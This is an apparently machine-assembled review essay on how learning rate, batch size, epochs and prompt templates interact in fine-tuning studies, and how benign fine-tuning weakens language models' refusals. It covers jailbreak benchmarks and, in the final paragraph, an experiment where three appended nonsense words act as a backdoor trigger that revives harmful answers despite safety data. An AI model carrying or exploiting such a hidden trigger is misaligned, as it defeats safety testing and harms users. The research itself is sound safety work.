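This is a crossover interaction between the method and the learning rate. It is much too large to be chance, since the standard deviation across runs was below 1 point in every cell shown. A team would report a clear win for PiSSA if it used 2×10⁻⁵ for both methods, and a clear loss if it used 1.1×10⁻³. The methods score 20.68% and 20.46% at their best learning rates, so the practical problem with such a comparison is a poorly tuned baseline.

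The learning rate also interacted with the batch size. For plain LoRA, increasing the batch size from 16 to 128 lowered accuracy from 20.00% to 15.92% at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁴, but raised it from 11.71% to 20.32% at 1.1×10⁻³. This eightfold increase raised the best learning rate by a factor of 5.6, between the factors of 2.8 and 8 given by the square-root and linear scaling rules.

PiSSA's weakness at high learning rates also depended on the model. At a learning rate of 1.1×10⁻³ and a batch size of 128, PiSSA was 3.4 points behind plain LoRA on Gemma. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama model with the same settings, PiSSA scored 27.83% in mathematics and 26.90% in coding, while every other method fell to near zero on at least one of the two tasks. A comparison at that learning rate would favour a different method on each model.

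Tuning did not remove every difference. On Gemma, PiSSA was up to 1.67 points behind plain LoRA at low ranks and 0.33 points ahead at the highest rank, though the smaller gaps are within the variation between runs. Lee and colleagues kept the learning-rate schedule and several other settings fixed. They also mention LoRA-One, a variant they did not re-test, which had a reported lead of about 2% under a thorough sweep of learning rates.

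*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, agrees with the main result. Over 3,000 experiments with 20 variants on 22 tasks, including image classification, showed that plain LoRA matches or beats most variants when its settings are suitable, and that the learning rate matters more than the other settings. According to Lee and colleagues, the study used one size of language model with a fixed rank and training length, so it adds more variants and tasks but not more combinations of model size, rank and training length.

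Neither study measured refusals or harmful answers, and their results may not carry over to safety. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' runs, harmfulness rose and then fell while accuracy kept improving, so two methods with the same accuracy could be at different stages of that rise and fall. Tuning both methods for accuracy might therefore create or remove a difference in safety between them.

### Counts and re-tests in other fields

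In 2019, Andrea Saltelli and colleagues published a broader audit of other sciences. Saltelli had earlier made the geometric case against one-factor-at-a-time (OFAT) designs with Paola Annoni. For the audit, he and his colleagues reviewed highly cited papers from many disciplines that had tested how sensitive a mathematical model was to its inputs. They judged that 42% of the papers failed to explore the range of possible inputs properly, typically because the researchers had varied one input at a time.

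That figure is not directly comparable with the LoRA audit. Saltelli's group reviewed only papers that included a sensitivity analysis, so all of those researchers had at least tried to find out which inputs mattered. Lee and colleagues counted every paper that proposed a qualifying variant, whether or not its researchers had examined the settings. Rerunning a simulation with new inputs also often takes far less compute than retraining a language model. An audit of safety papers would have to choose between including only papers with a sensitivity analysis and including every paper that proposed a qualifying method, and the choice could change the result considerably.

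Reinforcement learning is closer to safety training, since the last step of RLHF often uses an algorithm called PPO. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Henderson and colleagues, who emphasised that settings and implementation details can strongly affect a study's conclusions, and Engstrom and colleagues, who traced a substantial part of the apparent gains in PPO's family of methods to details of the code. In language modelling, Lee and colleagues cite Melis and colleagues, who re-tested two published improvements to the LSTM, an older type of neural network. The gains had come from more careful tuning, and the standard LSTM performed best once every version was tuned fairly. These re-tests show that tuning can explain a published gain, but not how often it does, because researchers choose which claims to re-test.

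### Nine safety papers

Nine papers illustrate the range of practice in safety research. They are not a random sample, and a percentage calculated from them would say nothing reliable about the field. A single search for safety papers that describe their tuning supplied five:

- *PROBE* (2026) trains a model to audit whether AI agents comply with policies.
- *Less Data Approximates More* (2026) concerns models' confidence in high-stakes domains and is a borderline case as safety work.
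- *TamperBench* (2026) tests how well safeguards survive further training.
- *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) compares training methods for making bad outputs rarer.
- *HarmRLVR* (2025) studies an attack that undoes safety training.

Three more papers are included because their designs differ sharply. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied how harmless training data can damage safety. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on the same harmless data in nine languages. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) built a small dataset for refusal training. The ninth paper is the fine-tuning study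 by Vishnubhotla and colleagues.

| Paper | How it treated the learning rate | Other factors it varied |
|---|---|---|
| *PROBE* | One value | Reward weights, in a separate analysis |
| *Less Data Approximates More* | One value for all the baselines | Training method |
| Hawkins and colleagues | One value | Model, language and epochs together; LoRA scaling together with model and language |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | One value | Model, dataset, epochs and two LoRA settings together |
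| Guan and colleagues | Varied singly, and with the dataset in a separate experiment | Batch size and number of examples, each singly |
| *HarmRLVR* | Three values, each at its best epoch, on one model | Epochs, chosen again for each model |
| *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* | Searched together with loss weights | Training method and model |
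| *TamperBench* | Searched together with other training settings | Settings of two defences, in 30-trial searches |
| Li and colleagues | Varied together with epochs and batch size | Amounts of two kinds of data together |

Hawkins et al. and Vishnubhotla et al. varied several factors together but not the learning rate. The differences they report between models may therefore partly reflect how well one learning rate suits each model. The best learning rate can vary widely between models. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs*, the main learning rate chosen for a 135-million-weight model was 3×10⁻⁵, while the values for a 1-billion-weight model from another family were 1×10⁻⁷ and 3×10⁻⁷, between 100 and 300 times lower. The search was coarse, with steps of about a factor of three, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

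Guan and colleagues give the clearest example of a one-factor-at-a-time sweep. They changed the learning rate, the number of examples and the batch size in turn, and suggested a conservative learning rate as a simple way to limit the damage. With their default of 100 examples and five epochs, a batch size of 20 gives 25 updates and a batch size of 2 gives 250, so sweeping the batch size at one learning rate also changes the number of updates. A learning rate that is conservative for 25 updates may not be conservative for 250, and separate sweeps cannot show whether it is.

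### Equal settings and equal tuning

Researchers often use identical settings for every method and consider this fair. *Less Data Approximates More* uses the same learning rate for all its baselines. Li and colleagues used the same training settings for every dataset so that, in their view, any difference would come from the data alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead treats fairness as giving each method a comparable chance to perform well, even if the settings differ.

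Identical settings are adequate if the best values are the same for everything being compared. That is doubtful in Li and colleagues' comparison, because their dataset has 2,400 examples and the largest of the others, WildJailbreak, has about 262,000. With two epochs and a batch size of 32, training takes 150 updates on their dataset and over 16,000 on WildJailbreak. They had also tuned the shared settings on validation data at the scale of their own dataset.

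On Li and colleagues' overall score, which combines safety with willingness to answer harmless requests, the small dataset beat WildJailbreak by 82.3 to 79.4 on a Llama model and by 87.1 to 79.7 on a Qwen model. Better settings for WildJailbreak might close the gap on Llama. But when they trained the Llama model on a random 2,400 examples from WildJailbreak, which equalises the number of updates, it scored only 71.5. This makes the small dataset's advantage at equal size harder to attribute to training length, although the settings could still suit that dataset better.

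### Why a joint search can leave an interaction unreported

The four papers that searched the learning rate together with other settings did so mainly to find values that worked well. Such a search runs some of the combinations needed to detect an interaction, but readers cannot tell from the winning combination alone whether the settings interact.

In the invented table of learning rates and KL penalties, for example, a team that runs all four combinations would pick the low learning rate with the strong penalty, because it gives the lowest rate of harmful answers. The team would pick the same settings if the worst combination gave 7% harmful answers, the rate expected if the two effects simply added, instead of 30%. A paper that reports only the winning settings would therefore not show whether the interaction was 23 points, as in the table, or zero.

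Li and colleagues ran the largest grid of the nine papers. They trained a Llama model on 1,200 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, using all 108 combinations of six learning rates, three epoch counts and six batch sizes. They measured unsafe answers for all 108 combinations but over-refusal for only 60. The best combination on the combined score had a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, two epochs and a batch size of one per processor. That learning rate was the lowest in the grid, so a lower one might have been better. Li and colleagues plot the results but do not discuss whether the effect of one setting depended on another.

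They then used these settings to choose a data mix, crossing three amounts of safety data with five amounts of over-refusal data (harmless prompts that look harmful, with helpful answers). Here they print the result for every cell, so a reader can look for an interaction. These are the over-refusal rates at the corners of the grid:

| | 600 over-refusal examples | 1,400 over-refusal examples |
|---|---|---|
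| 1,000 safety examples | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| 1,400 safety examples | 5.0% | 1.6% |

Adding safety data raises over-refusal by 1.8 points in the left column and 0.6 in the right, an interaction of −1.2 points. But over-refusal grows by almost the same factor in both columns, 1.56 and 1.6, and with 500 test prompts, 1.2 points is only six answers. The grid therefore gives no good evidence that the two kinds of data interact. It also cannot show whether the best mix depends on the learning rate, because Li and colleagues kept the training settings fixed while varying the mix.

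An automated search makes interactions harder to estimate. *TamperBench* uses Optuna, a program that by default chooses each new trial based on earlier results. Trials tend to concentrate on combinations that perform well, so there may be few or no runs of the poor combinations that the estimate also needs.

Hawkins and colleagues published a table with a possible crossover that they do not discuss. They tested whether their main finding, that harmless fine-tuning changes safety, depended on a LoRA scaling factor that multiplies the effect of the added weights. They trained 27 extra models with a scaling of 2 instead of the usual 8, covering three base models, three languages and three seeds. Safety shifted at both scalings, and they concluded that the finding was not an artefact of this setting.

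For the Gemma model with 1 billion weights, however, the ranking of two languages depended on the scaling. The table gives the share of harmful English requests that the model complied with, averaged over three seeds:

| Fine-tuning language | Scaling of 2 | Scaling of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 44.1% | 65.5% |
| Portuguese | 36.8% | 72.0% |

Fine-tuning in Portuguese looks 7.3 points safer than fine-tuning in English at the lower scaling and 6.5 points less safe at the higher one, an interaction of 13.8 points. The table does not include the spread between seeds, but with three runs per cell, the interaction would be at least two standard errors from zero if the standard deviation between seeds was about 6 points or less. The interaction is also one of several comparisons a reader could pick from the table, so it needs new runs before anyone relies on it. The check was enough to show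 that fine-tuning changes safety at both scalings, but a study that used only one scaling could have ranked the two languages incorrectly for the other.

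## Refusal after further fine-tuning

Hawkins and colleagues' language experiments are part of a longer debate about whether fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless data weakens its refusals. Developers often fine-tune a finished model for a task without intending to change how it handles harmful requests. Since 2023, several teams have re-tested whether this weakens refusals, using other learning rates, batch sizes, datasets and prompts, and some of their results conflict.

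### The original experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on datasets of ordinary instructions and answers, including Alpaca (about 50,000 examples after they removed those related to safety) and Dolly (about 14,600). For Llama, they followed the official recipe and trained all the weights for one epoch, using the AdamW optimizer, a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 128. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5, counting only a 5 as harmful.

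Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after training on Alpaca, and from 0.6% to 12.1% after training on Dolly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly.

Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training does not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Later papers often state the claim more strongly. For example, Chen, Shen and colleagues (*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, 2025) treat it as an established observation that fine-tuning for capability inevitably compromises safety.

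The original experiments already contained evidence that the damage depends on the settings. Qi and colleagues trained Llama on Alpaca with every combination of two learning rates and four batch sizes, and measured these rates of harmful answers:

| Learning rate | Batch size 16 | Batch size 32 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10⁻⁵ | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 5×10⁻⁵ | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

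The higher learning rate raises the rate of harmful answers by 22.8 percentage points at a batch size of 16 and by 18.1 at 128, an interaction of 4.7 points. But at every batch size it roughly doubles the rate (by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1) and raises the log-odds by a similar amount (0.86 to 1.03). With 330 requests and no repeated runs, these small differences could easily be chance. The grid therefore shows two main effects and no clear interaction over this range.

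The results also don't fit the square-root rule for Adam-type optimizers, under which cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 should have about the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 2.8. Multiplying the learning rate by 2.5 doubled harmful answers, but the smaller batch size raised them by only 36% to 47%. The rule is meant to keep training noise constant, and developers evidently can't use it to predict how much a change will reduce safety.

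### Better settings, and a weak baseline

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argued in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training settings cause much of the damage to safety others had attributed to fine-tuning itself. They ran most experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat and further tests on smaller Llama, Qwen and Phi models. Their main safety test was AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, and they counted an answer as safe if it contained a stock refusal phrase such as "I cannot".

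After ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly, Llama had an attack success rate (ASR) of 15.96%. Better settings lowered the ASR to 4.62% and raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of instruction following scored out of 10, from 4.46 to 4.89. With Alpaca, the better settings lowered the ASR from 18.46% to 8.08%, but the MT-Bench score also fell, from 4.98 to 4.67.

The gain was smaller on harder tests. On WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to get around refusals, better settings reduced the Llama model's ASR only from 57.5% to 48.9%. Its compliance with harmless prompts from the same collection also fell, from 80.5% to 74.8%. Some of the apparent recovery of safety may therefore come from the model refusing more often in general. The Qwen and Phi models followed the same pattern. They improved greatly on AdvBench, but their compliance with harmless prompts fell by five to nine points.

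Kim and colleagues describe their baseline settings as those of the original study, but they used a batch size of 8 on each of two processors, while Qi and colleagues had used 128 for their main result. In the grid above, smaller batches made the model more harmful. Both papers report a figure of about 16%, but one comes from GPT-4's scores after training on Alpaca and the other from refusal phrases after training on Dolly.

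Qi and colleagues also tested their Alpaca-trained Llama on AdvBench with a search for refusal keywords, which allows a closer comparison. The model's ASR was 5.2%, lower than the 8.08% that Kim and colleagues reached after tuning. The keyword lists and prompts may differ, so this gap means little. But Kim and colleagues' re-test started from an ASR of 18.46%, and much of the improvement may have come from undoing the effect of an unusually small batch. Their broader conclusion, that the settings strongly affect how much safety a model loses, is still consistent with the original grid.

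Different settings may also explain a disagreement about low-rank adaptation (LoRA). In Kim and colleagues' tests on Dolly, LoRA gave an ASR of 3.7%, against 16.0% for full fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues found LoRA more harmful on Alpaca, at 25.2% against 16.1%, but they used a batch size of 16 for LoRA and 128 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning with a batch size of 16 gave 23.6%, which removes most of the difference, although the learning rates still differed.

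### Averaging the weights

Kim and colleagues also proposed keeping a running average of the model's weights during training. After each update, the rule is

new average = m × old average + (1 − m) × current weights

where m sets how much of the old average to keep. The average starts from the original safety-trained model, and the aim is to retain some of its behaviour. With this method, the ASR was 2.7% after training on Dolly and 3.1% after training on Alpaca. The MT-Bench scores were 4.33 and 5.38, close to or above those of ordinary fine-tuning.

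On Dolly, raising m from 0.01 to 0.25 lowered the ASR from 10.2% to 2.7%. An m of 0.4 eliminated unsafe answers on the test but lowered the MT-Bench score to 3.29. These runs varied only m, so they do not show whether the best value depends on the learning rate.

The averaging rule keeps a fraction m of the previous average at each step. If training continues from the averaged weights, the rule shrinks every update by a factor of 1 − m, which is the same as lowering the learning rate. If the average is only a separate copy, the original model's share of it after t updates is mᵗ, which for m = 0.25 is less than one part in a million after ten updates. Neither case readily explains such a large measured improvement, so the case for the method rests more on that measurement than on the explanation that it preserves the original weights.

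### Epochs and the learning rate

A re-test of the number of epochs comes closest to identifying a missed interaction. Qi and colleagues found that training longer on Alpaca did not make the models more harmful. After one, three and five epochs, Llama's rate of harmful answers was 16.1%, 16.7% and 13.0%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's was 31.8%, 27.3% and 23.0%. They suggested that overfitting had made the models worse at answering questions, including harmful ones.

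Kim and colleagues say this result holds when the learning rate is high, such as 5×10⁻⁵, because the model moves away from its safe state early and does not return. They report that at a lower rate, the attack success rate fell from 15.56% to 8.56% with similar or better utility. If the fall happened during training, extra epochs had little effect at the high learning rate but lowered the attack success rate by 7 percentage points at the low one. Varying epochs only at the high rate would not have revealed this difference.

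This evidence is weaker than it appears. The wording could also describe a comparison between the two learning rates, in which case the 7 points would be an effect of the learning rate, not an interaction. Kim and colleagues do not state the lower rate when they describe the result. The explanation also fits the original experiment poorly, since Qi and colleagues ran their epoch sweep at 2×10⁻⁵, not 5×10⁻⁵.

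The 7-point difference could also be due to chance. Fraser and colleagues trained each of their models with five seeds, and a small Llama model's rate of harmful answers after four epochs on Dolly ranged from 73% to 82%. That was their most extreme case, and it was on a different test, but a 7-point difference without repeated runs still needs confirmation.

The rest of the re-test does not fill the gap, because Kim and colleagues swept the batch size, learning rate and gradient accumulation separately and did not cross them. They did train for more epochs when a setting slowed learning, which makes the comparisons fairer than those in a strict one-factor-at-a-time (OFAT) sweep. Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients from several batches before updating the weights, so it is largely another way of increasing the batch size. The three sweeps therefore cover closer to two separate factors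 than three.

### Why studies disagree about longer training

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found that longer training on GSM8K's school mathematics problems made Llama-2-7b-chat more harmful. Its accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) both generally rose over six epochs. Fraser and colleagues pointed out that this conflicts with the earlier result. In their own experiments on two other models, harmful answers rose or stayed level with more epochs.

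| | Qi and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues | Fraser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3.2 1B, Mistral 7B |
| Training data | Alpaca | GSM8K | Alpaca, Dolly |
| Learning rate | 2×10⁻⁵ | 1×10⁻⁴ | 2×10⁻⁵ |
| Safety test | Their own 330 requests | DirectHarm4 | SORRY-Bench |
| Harm with more epochs | Level or slightly lower | Higher | Higher or level |

The learning rate alone cannot easily explain the disagreement, because Fraser and colleagues used the same nominal rate as Qi and colleagues. But Fraser and colleagues used LoRA, which usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so their models may have changed more slowly and still have been at a stage where harmfulness was rising. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw harmfulness rise for about two epochs and then fall, so studies that cover different stretches of training could report opposite trends.

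Epochs are also a poor unit for comparing the two studies because they differ in length. An epoch on Alpaca in the original study took about 390 updates, while one in Fraser and colleagues' experiments took about 230, so their five epochs involved roughly as many updates as three of the original ones.

Part of the conflict may be due to chance. The drop from 16.1% to 13.0% for the original Llama model is about ten answers out of 330, which is well within chance and compatible with no change or even a small rise. The larger fall for GPT-3.5 Turbo is harder to attribute to chance, but OpenAI's service let users control only the number of epochs. Different settings could explain the remaining disagreement, but the three studies differ in too many ways to identify which ones. Identifying them would require an experiment that tests combinations of learning rate, dataset and number of epochs on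 a single safety test.

### A crossover between training and test prompts

Lyu and colleagues provide much firmer evidence of an interaction, in this case between the prompt template used in training and the one used in testing. A template is fixed text that surrounds each user's request before it reaches the model. The plain template only marks the request as part of a chat. Another adds a safety prompt telling the model to be helpful while avoiding harmful content.

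Developers usually use the same template for fine-tuning and for the finished product. Lyu and colleagues tried every combination of training and test templates and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 direct harmful requests from categories in which fine-tuned models often fail. In the column headings, the first word is the training template and the second is the test template.

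| Model and training data | Plain, plain | Plain, safety | Safety, plain | Safety, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 11.0% | 1.1% | 6.8% | 18.1% |
| Llama-2, OpenOrca | 36.3% | 2.5% | 18.5% | 21.5% |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 77.3% | 19.0% | 74.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 22.8% | 4.5% | 36.3% | 27.0% |

An OFAT study of the Llama model in the first row would use the plain template in both stages as its baseline. Adding the safety prompt only in training lowers the ASR by 4.2 points, and adding it only in testing lowers it by 9.9 points. Adding it in both raises the ASR to 18.1%, which is worse than the baseline, even though the sum of the two separate effects would take the ASR below zero. A team that saw only the separate effects might well adopt both changes, because each looks helpful on its own.

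The interaction in this row is 21.2 points. Each factor's effect changes sign when the other factor changes, so no order-preserving change of scale could remove the interaction. The figures are averages over three seeds, and the reported spread gives the interaction a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. GPT-4 judged the answers, but its errors could explain the pattern only if they varied by tens of points between similar models.

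The other rows come from single runs. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo with the safety prompt was harmful with both test templates, so the crossover does not appear there. For Mistral, training with the safety prompt made almost no difference with the plain test template but added 29 points when testing also used the safety prompt. The form of the interaction thus depends on the model. In every row, however, the best of the four combinations was training without the safety prompt and testing with it, which is what Lyu and colleagues recommend.

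The recommended combination lowers accuracy only slightly. The Llama model trained on GSM8K scored 30.0% on mathematics with it and 33.5% with the safety prompt at both stages, compared with 20.3% for the original model under the plain template. Lyu and colleagues do not know why the combination works. The model may learn to answer compliantly in the format of its training examples, and so keep more of its earlier refusals when prompted in a format absent from fine-tuning.

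This also limits the original claim. Qi and colleagues kept the system prompt the same in training and testing so that a change of prompt could not explain a change in safety. That control was sensible, but it meant they measured the effect of fine-tuning only where the formats matched, which is where Lyu and colleagues often found the most damage.

### Which data do the damage

The choice of harmless dataset can matter more than the training settings. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, Llama's ASR was 15.96% after training on Dolly and 18.46% after training on Alpaca, but 0% after training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, and 0.19% after training on 50,000. The smaller ORCA set gave a higher MT-Bench score than Dolly, which is about the same size, and the larger one gave a slightly higher score than Alpaca, so a failure to learn does not explain the ORCA models'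 low ASR.

A near-zero result on AdvBench can be misleading, though. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama on 600,000 examples from OpenOrca, a public dataset of the same kind. With the plain template throughout, the model's ASR was 2.1% on AdvBench and 36.3% on DirectHarm4. The model could refuse AdvBench requests so easily that a floor effect hid most of the damage. The ORCA models in the other study had far less training and may have been safe, but AdvBench results alone are not enough to establish that.

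Kim and colleagues considered whether ORCA is safe because it resembles safety-training data. ORCA scored higher than Alpaca and Dolly on their similarity measure, but all the scores were tiny (0.013 for ORCA and 0.005 or less for the others). They doubted that similarity could fully explain the result.

Fraser and colleagues tested another explanation by keeping the Alpaca and Dolly questions but changing the answers. They had a small Llama model write its own answers, then fine-tuned it on those. These models were much less harmful than models trained on the original answers, and with Dolly questions, safety improved after one epoch. The mechanics of fine-tuning were the same, so the damage must come largely from the answers, perhaps because their content or style is unfamiliar to the model.

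In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to rank individual training examples by risk. They define a danger direction as the change in the weights when a model trains on harmful answers, and a safety direction as the change when it trains on safety preferences. For each example, they calculate the update it would cause, scale it to unit length, and measure how closely it aligns with each direction. The risk score is the alignment with the danger direction minus the alignment with the safety direction, summed over the parts of the model that LoRA changes.

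The learning rate multiplies the whole update, so dividing by the update's length cancels it, and each example has the same score at every learning rate. The method in effect assumes that any interaction is without a crossover, so a higher learning rate may increase the harm from risky data but will not make safe data riskier than risky data.

Wang and colleagues report that the scores transfer across model architectures, across model sizes, and from LoRA to full fine-tuning, which gives this assumption some support. But Hawkins and colleagues' table shows a possible crossover between language and LoRA scaling. If the crossover is real, a single ranking of the data could mislead a developer who uses a different scaling.

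### A threshold in the weights

Wang and colleagues also followed a Qwen model as it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. At first, its weights moved quickly in the danger direction, from 0 to about 6 on their scale, while its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the safety score dropped below 1. Other researchers use the term "safety basin" for the region where a model's weights can move without much loss of safety.

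Kim and colleagues found something similar by adding random noise to a Llama model's weights. As the noise increased, the model's general ability declined only slowly, but at a certain noise level the model stopped refusing harmful requests. A model can therefore still do well on ordinary tests after it is no longer safe.

Such a threshold would make otherwise unrelated settings interact. Suppose that doubling either the learning rate or the number of epochs moves the weights further but leaves them inside the basin. Doubling both could move them outside it, but an OFAT study would find each change harmless. If the baseline were already outside the basin, either change might reduce safety only slightly, since most of it would already be gone.

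The threshold would explain why extra epochs do little at a high learning rate. It does not explain why the ASR would fall with extra epochs at a lower rate, because more training would normally move the weights further from where they started. It also does not fit the original grid very well, because the effect of the learning rate there was close to a constant ratio.

### Tuning for retention

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) asked a broader version of the same question: how much of its existing ability does a model lose during supervised fine-tuning? Earlier researchers had reported heavy forgetting, attributed it to training on outside examples, and favoured on-policy methods, which train the model on text it generates itself. Joshi and colleagues suspected that comparisons between the two approaches had used poor settings for supervised fine-tuning.

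Researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on chemistry questions, software tool use, and US bar exam questions. For each task, they ran all 21 combinations of seven learning rates and three batch sizes, with three seeds and two epochs. They then measured the new skill and nine existing ones, including resistance to jailbreaks and refusal of harmful prompts.

On the tool task, a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵ with a batch size of 64 gave 67.4% accuracy but lowered the average over six existing skills from 65.0% to 54.3%. A learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵ with a batch size of 16 gave 66.3% accuracy and lowered the average only to 63.5%. Choosing settings by accuracy on the tool task alone would select the first combination, which is 1.1 points better on that task but 9.2 points worse on the existing skills.

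On a Llama model, supervised fine-tuning with settings based on an earlier paper raised accuracy on a general-knowledge test by 9.3 points but lowered scores on existing skills by 33.0 points. With a lower learning rate and a smaller batch size, it raised accuracy by 12.1 points with no loss of existing skills. An on-policy reinforcement learning method raised accuracy by 12.0 points and lowered scores on existing skills by 1.2, so most of its apparent advantage over supervised fine-tuning came from comparing it with a badly tuned baseline.

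Both of these comparisons change the learning rate and the batch size together, so they cannot separate the two effects, but the full grid can. Joshi and colleagues found a critical learning rate above which forgetting becomes catastrophic, which they define as an average loss of more than 12 points. Below that rate, a batch size of 16 generally matched or beat larger batches on the new task without extra forgetting, but above it, the effect of batch size varied between tasks and methods. A conclusion drawn from a sweep of batch sizes at one learning rate could therefore fail on the other side of the threshold.

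A likely reason small batches help is that, over two epochs, a batch size of 16 gives four times as many updates as a batch size of 64. At a low learning rate, the model needs those updates to learn the task.

This advice conflicts with the original safety grid, where a batch size of 16 was more harmful than 64 even at 2×10⁻⁵. The models, data and measures all differ. Joshi and colleagues base their conclusion about batch size on an average over nine skills, only one of which is refusal, so a small batch could weaken refusals without changing the average much.

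The safety scores of the chosen models suggest this concern is justified. The table gives the supervised fine-tuning settings with the best combined result for new and existing skills. WildJailbreak tests resistance to jailbreaks, WildGuardTest tests refusal of harmful prompts, and higher scores are better on both.

| Model | Gain on new task | Average loss on existing skills | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest |
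|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | – | 21.5% | 77.2% |
| Chemistry | 34.6 points | 1.4 points | 18.0% | 75.1% |
| Tool use | 28.5 points | 2.8 points | 17.6% | 73.8% |
| Bar exam | 23.3 points | 9.9 points | 10.7% | 65.2% |

Even with these settings, both safety scores fell on every task. Training on chemistry lowered the average score by only 1.4 points, but it cut the already low jailbreak score by about a sixth. Training on the bar exam cut the jailbreak score in half. These drops are hard to see in the average because scores on multiple-choice tests, such as general knowledge, hardly changed. Most of the loss came from tests that require the model to write an answer, including both safety tests.

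A third epoch at low learning rates improved the chemistry results slightly, with little change in retention, but the gains were smaller than those at higher rates. This is more evidence that the effect of epochs depends on the learning rate a study starts from, though the team measured the effect on existing skills in general, not on refusal alone.

Joshi and colleagues also suggest a shorter search. It starts with the smallest batch, tries lower learning rates if the model forgets more than 2 points and higher ones otherwise, and then tries a larger batch. On their three tasks, it tested four combinations instead of 21 and found the best setting on two. Like the adaptive OFAT procedure that Frey and colleagues studied, it can find a good configuration without revealing how the settings interact. For safety work, the limit on forgetting would need to apply separately to the refusal tests.

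### Whether some loss is unavoidable

Chen and colleagues argue that the conflict between safety and capability is fundamental. They analyse a developer who trains on a new task while also training on safety examples, with a weight λ on the safety part. As λ grows, their upper limit on the loss of safety shrinks in proportion to 1/λ, apart from terms for how poorly the safety examples represent the model's original safety training. Their upper limit on the loss of capability is

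λ × the sum, over prompts x found in both datasets, of q(x) × KL(x)

Here q(x) is prompt x's share of the safety data, and KL(x) is the KL divergence between the two datasets' answers to x. A higher λ therefore protects safety but allows a greater loss on the new task.

The formula contains an interaction, since λ multiplies the overlap between the datasets. Raising λ may reduce capability considerably if the same prompts appear in both datasets with conflicting answers, but if no prompt appears in both, the sum is zero and the theorem rules out any loss of capability at any λ. Harmful requests rarely appear in a mathematics dataset, so for much harmless fine-tuning the theory gives little reason to expect a conflict. However, it assumes a model flexible enough to learn the desired answers to both kinds of prompt, which real training may not achieve.

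Chen and colleagues also consider a developer who keeps the weights within a fixed distance of the original model. Safety can then degrade by at most that distance multiplied by the steepest nearby slope of the safety loss. This matches the idea of a safety basin, where the safety loss is flat and the weights can change more without making the model less safe.

All of these results are upper limits on the damage, so they cannot prove that any damage must occur. The experiments do show a trade-off as λ varies, but they measure safety by how well a Llama model predicts answers from Orca, a general instruction dataset. None tests whether the model refuses harmful requests.

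The bar exam results are better evidence that some trade-offs survive tuning. When Joshi and colleagues limited the average loss on existing skills to 2 points, supervised fine-tuning gained only 7.3 points on the bar exam, compared with 23.3 points when they accepted a loss of 9.9 points. The same limit still allowed a gain of 34.6 points on chemistry. With a limit of 3 points, an on-policy method gained 18.5 points on the bar exam, so the trade-off depends on the training method as well as the task.

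In some of the original experiments, by contrast, fine-tuning weakened refusals without making the model more capable. Lyu and colleagues found that training Llama on Alpaca cut its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, from 82.9% to about 26%. A developer would have no reason to use that model even if it were perfectly safe. Such experiments show that harmless data can weaken refusals, but not that a developer must accept weaker refusals to get a more capable model.

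### Safety examples and harmful data

Developers can also mix refusals into the fine-tuning data, but the measured benefit again depends on how researchers test the model. Lyu and colleagues added 2,483 harmful requests with safe answers to GSM8K. When they used the plain template for both training and testing, the attack success rate on DirectHarm4 fell from 11.0% to 0.25%, which is lower than the original model's rate.

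They then wrote 100 requests that begin like a mathematics problem and end by asking for something harmful. The original model's ASR on these was 4%. Fine-tuning on GSM8K raised it to 22%, and adding the safety examples reduced it only to 14%. The safety examples had nearly eliminated failures on requests that resembled them but removed less than half of the increase on requests that resembled the mathematics data. When the safety prompt was used only in testing, the ASR on the same requests was 5% without the safety examples, which left little room for improvement, and 4% with them.

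Qi and colleagues found a more extreme case with deliberately harmful data. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 91.8%, and mixing in 100 safety examples reduced it to 23.0%. They then trained on the same mixture, but with three nonsense words at the end of every harmful request. This model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of ordinary test requests, but to 63.3% when those words followed the request. Someone who tested it only without those words would have concluded that the safety examples worked better than before.

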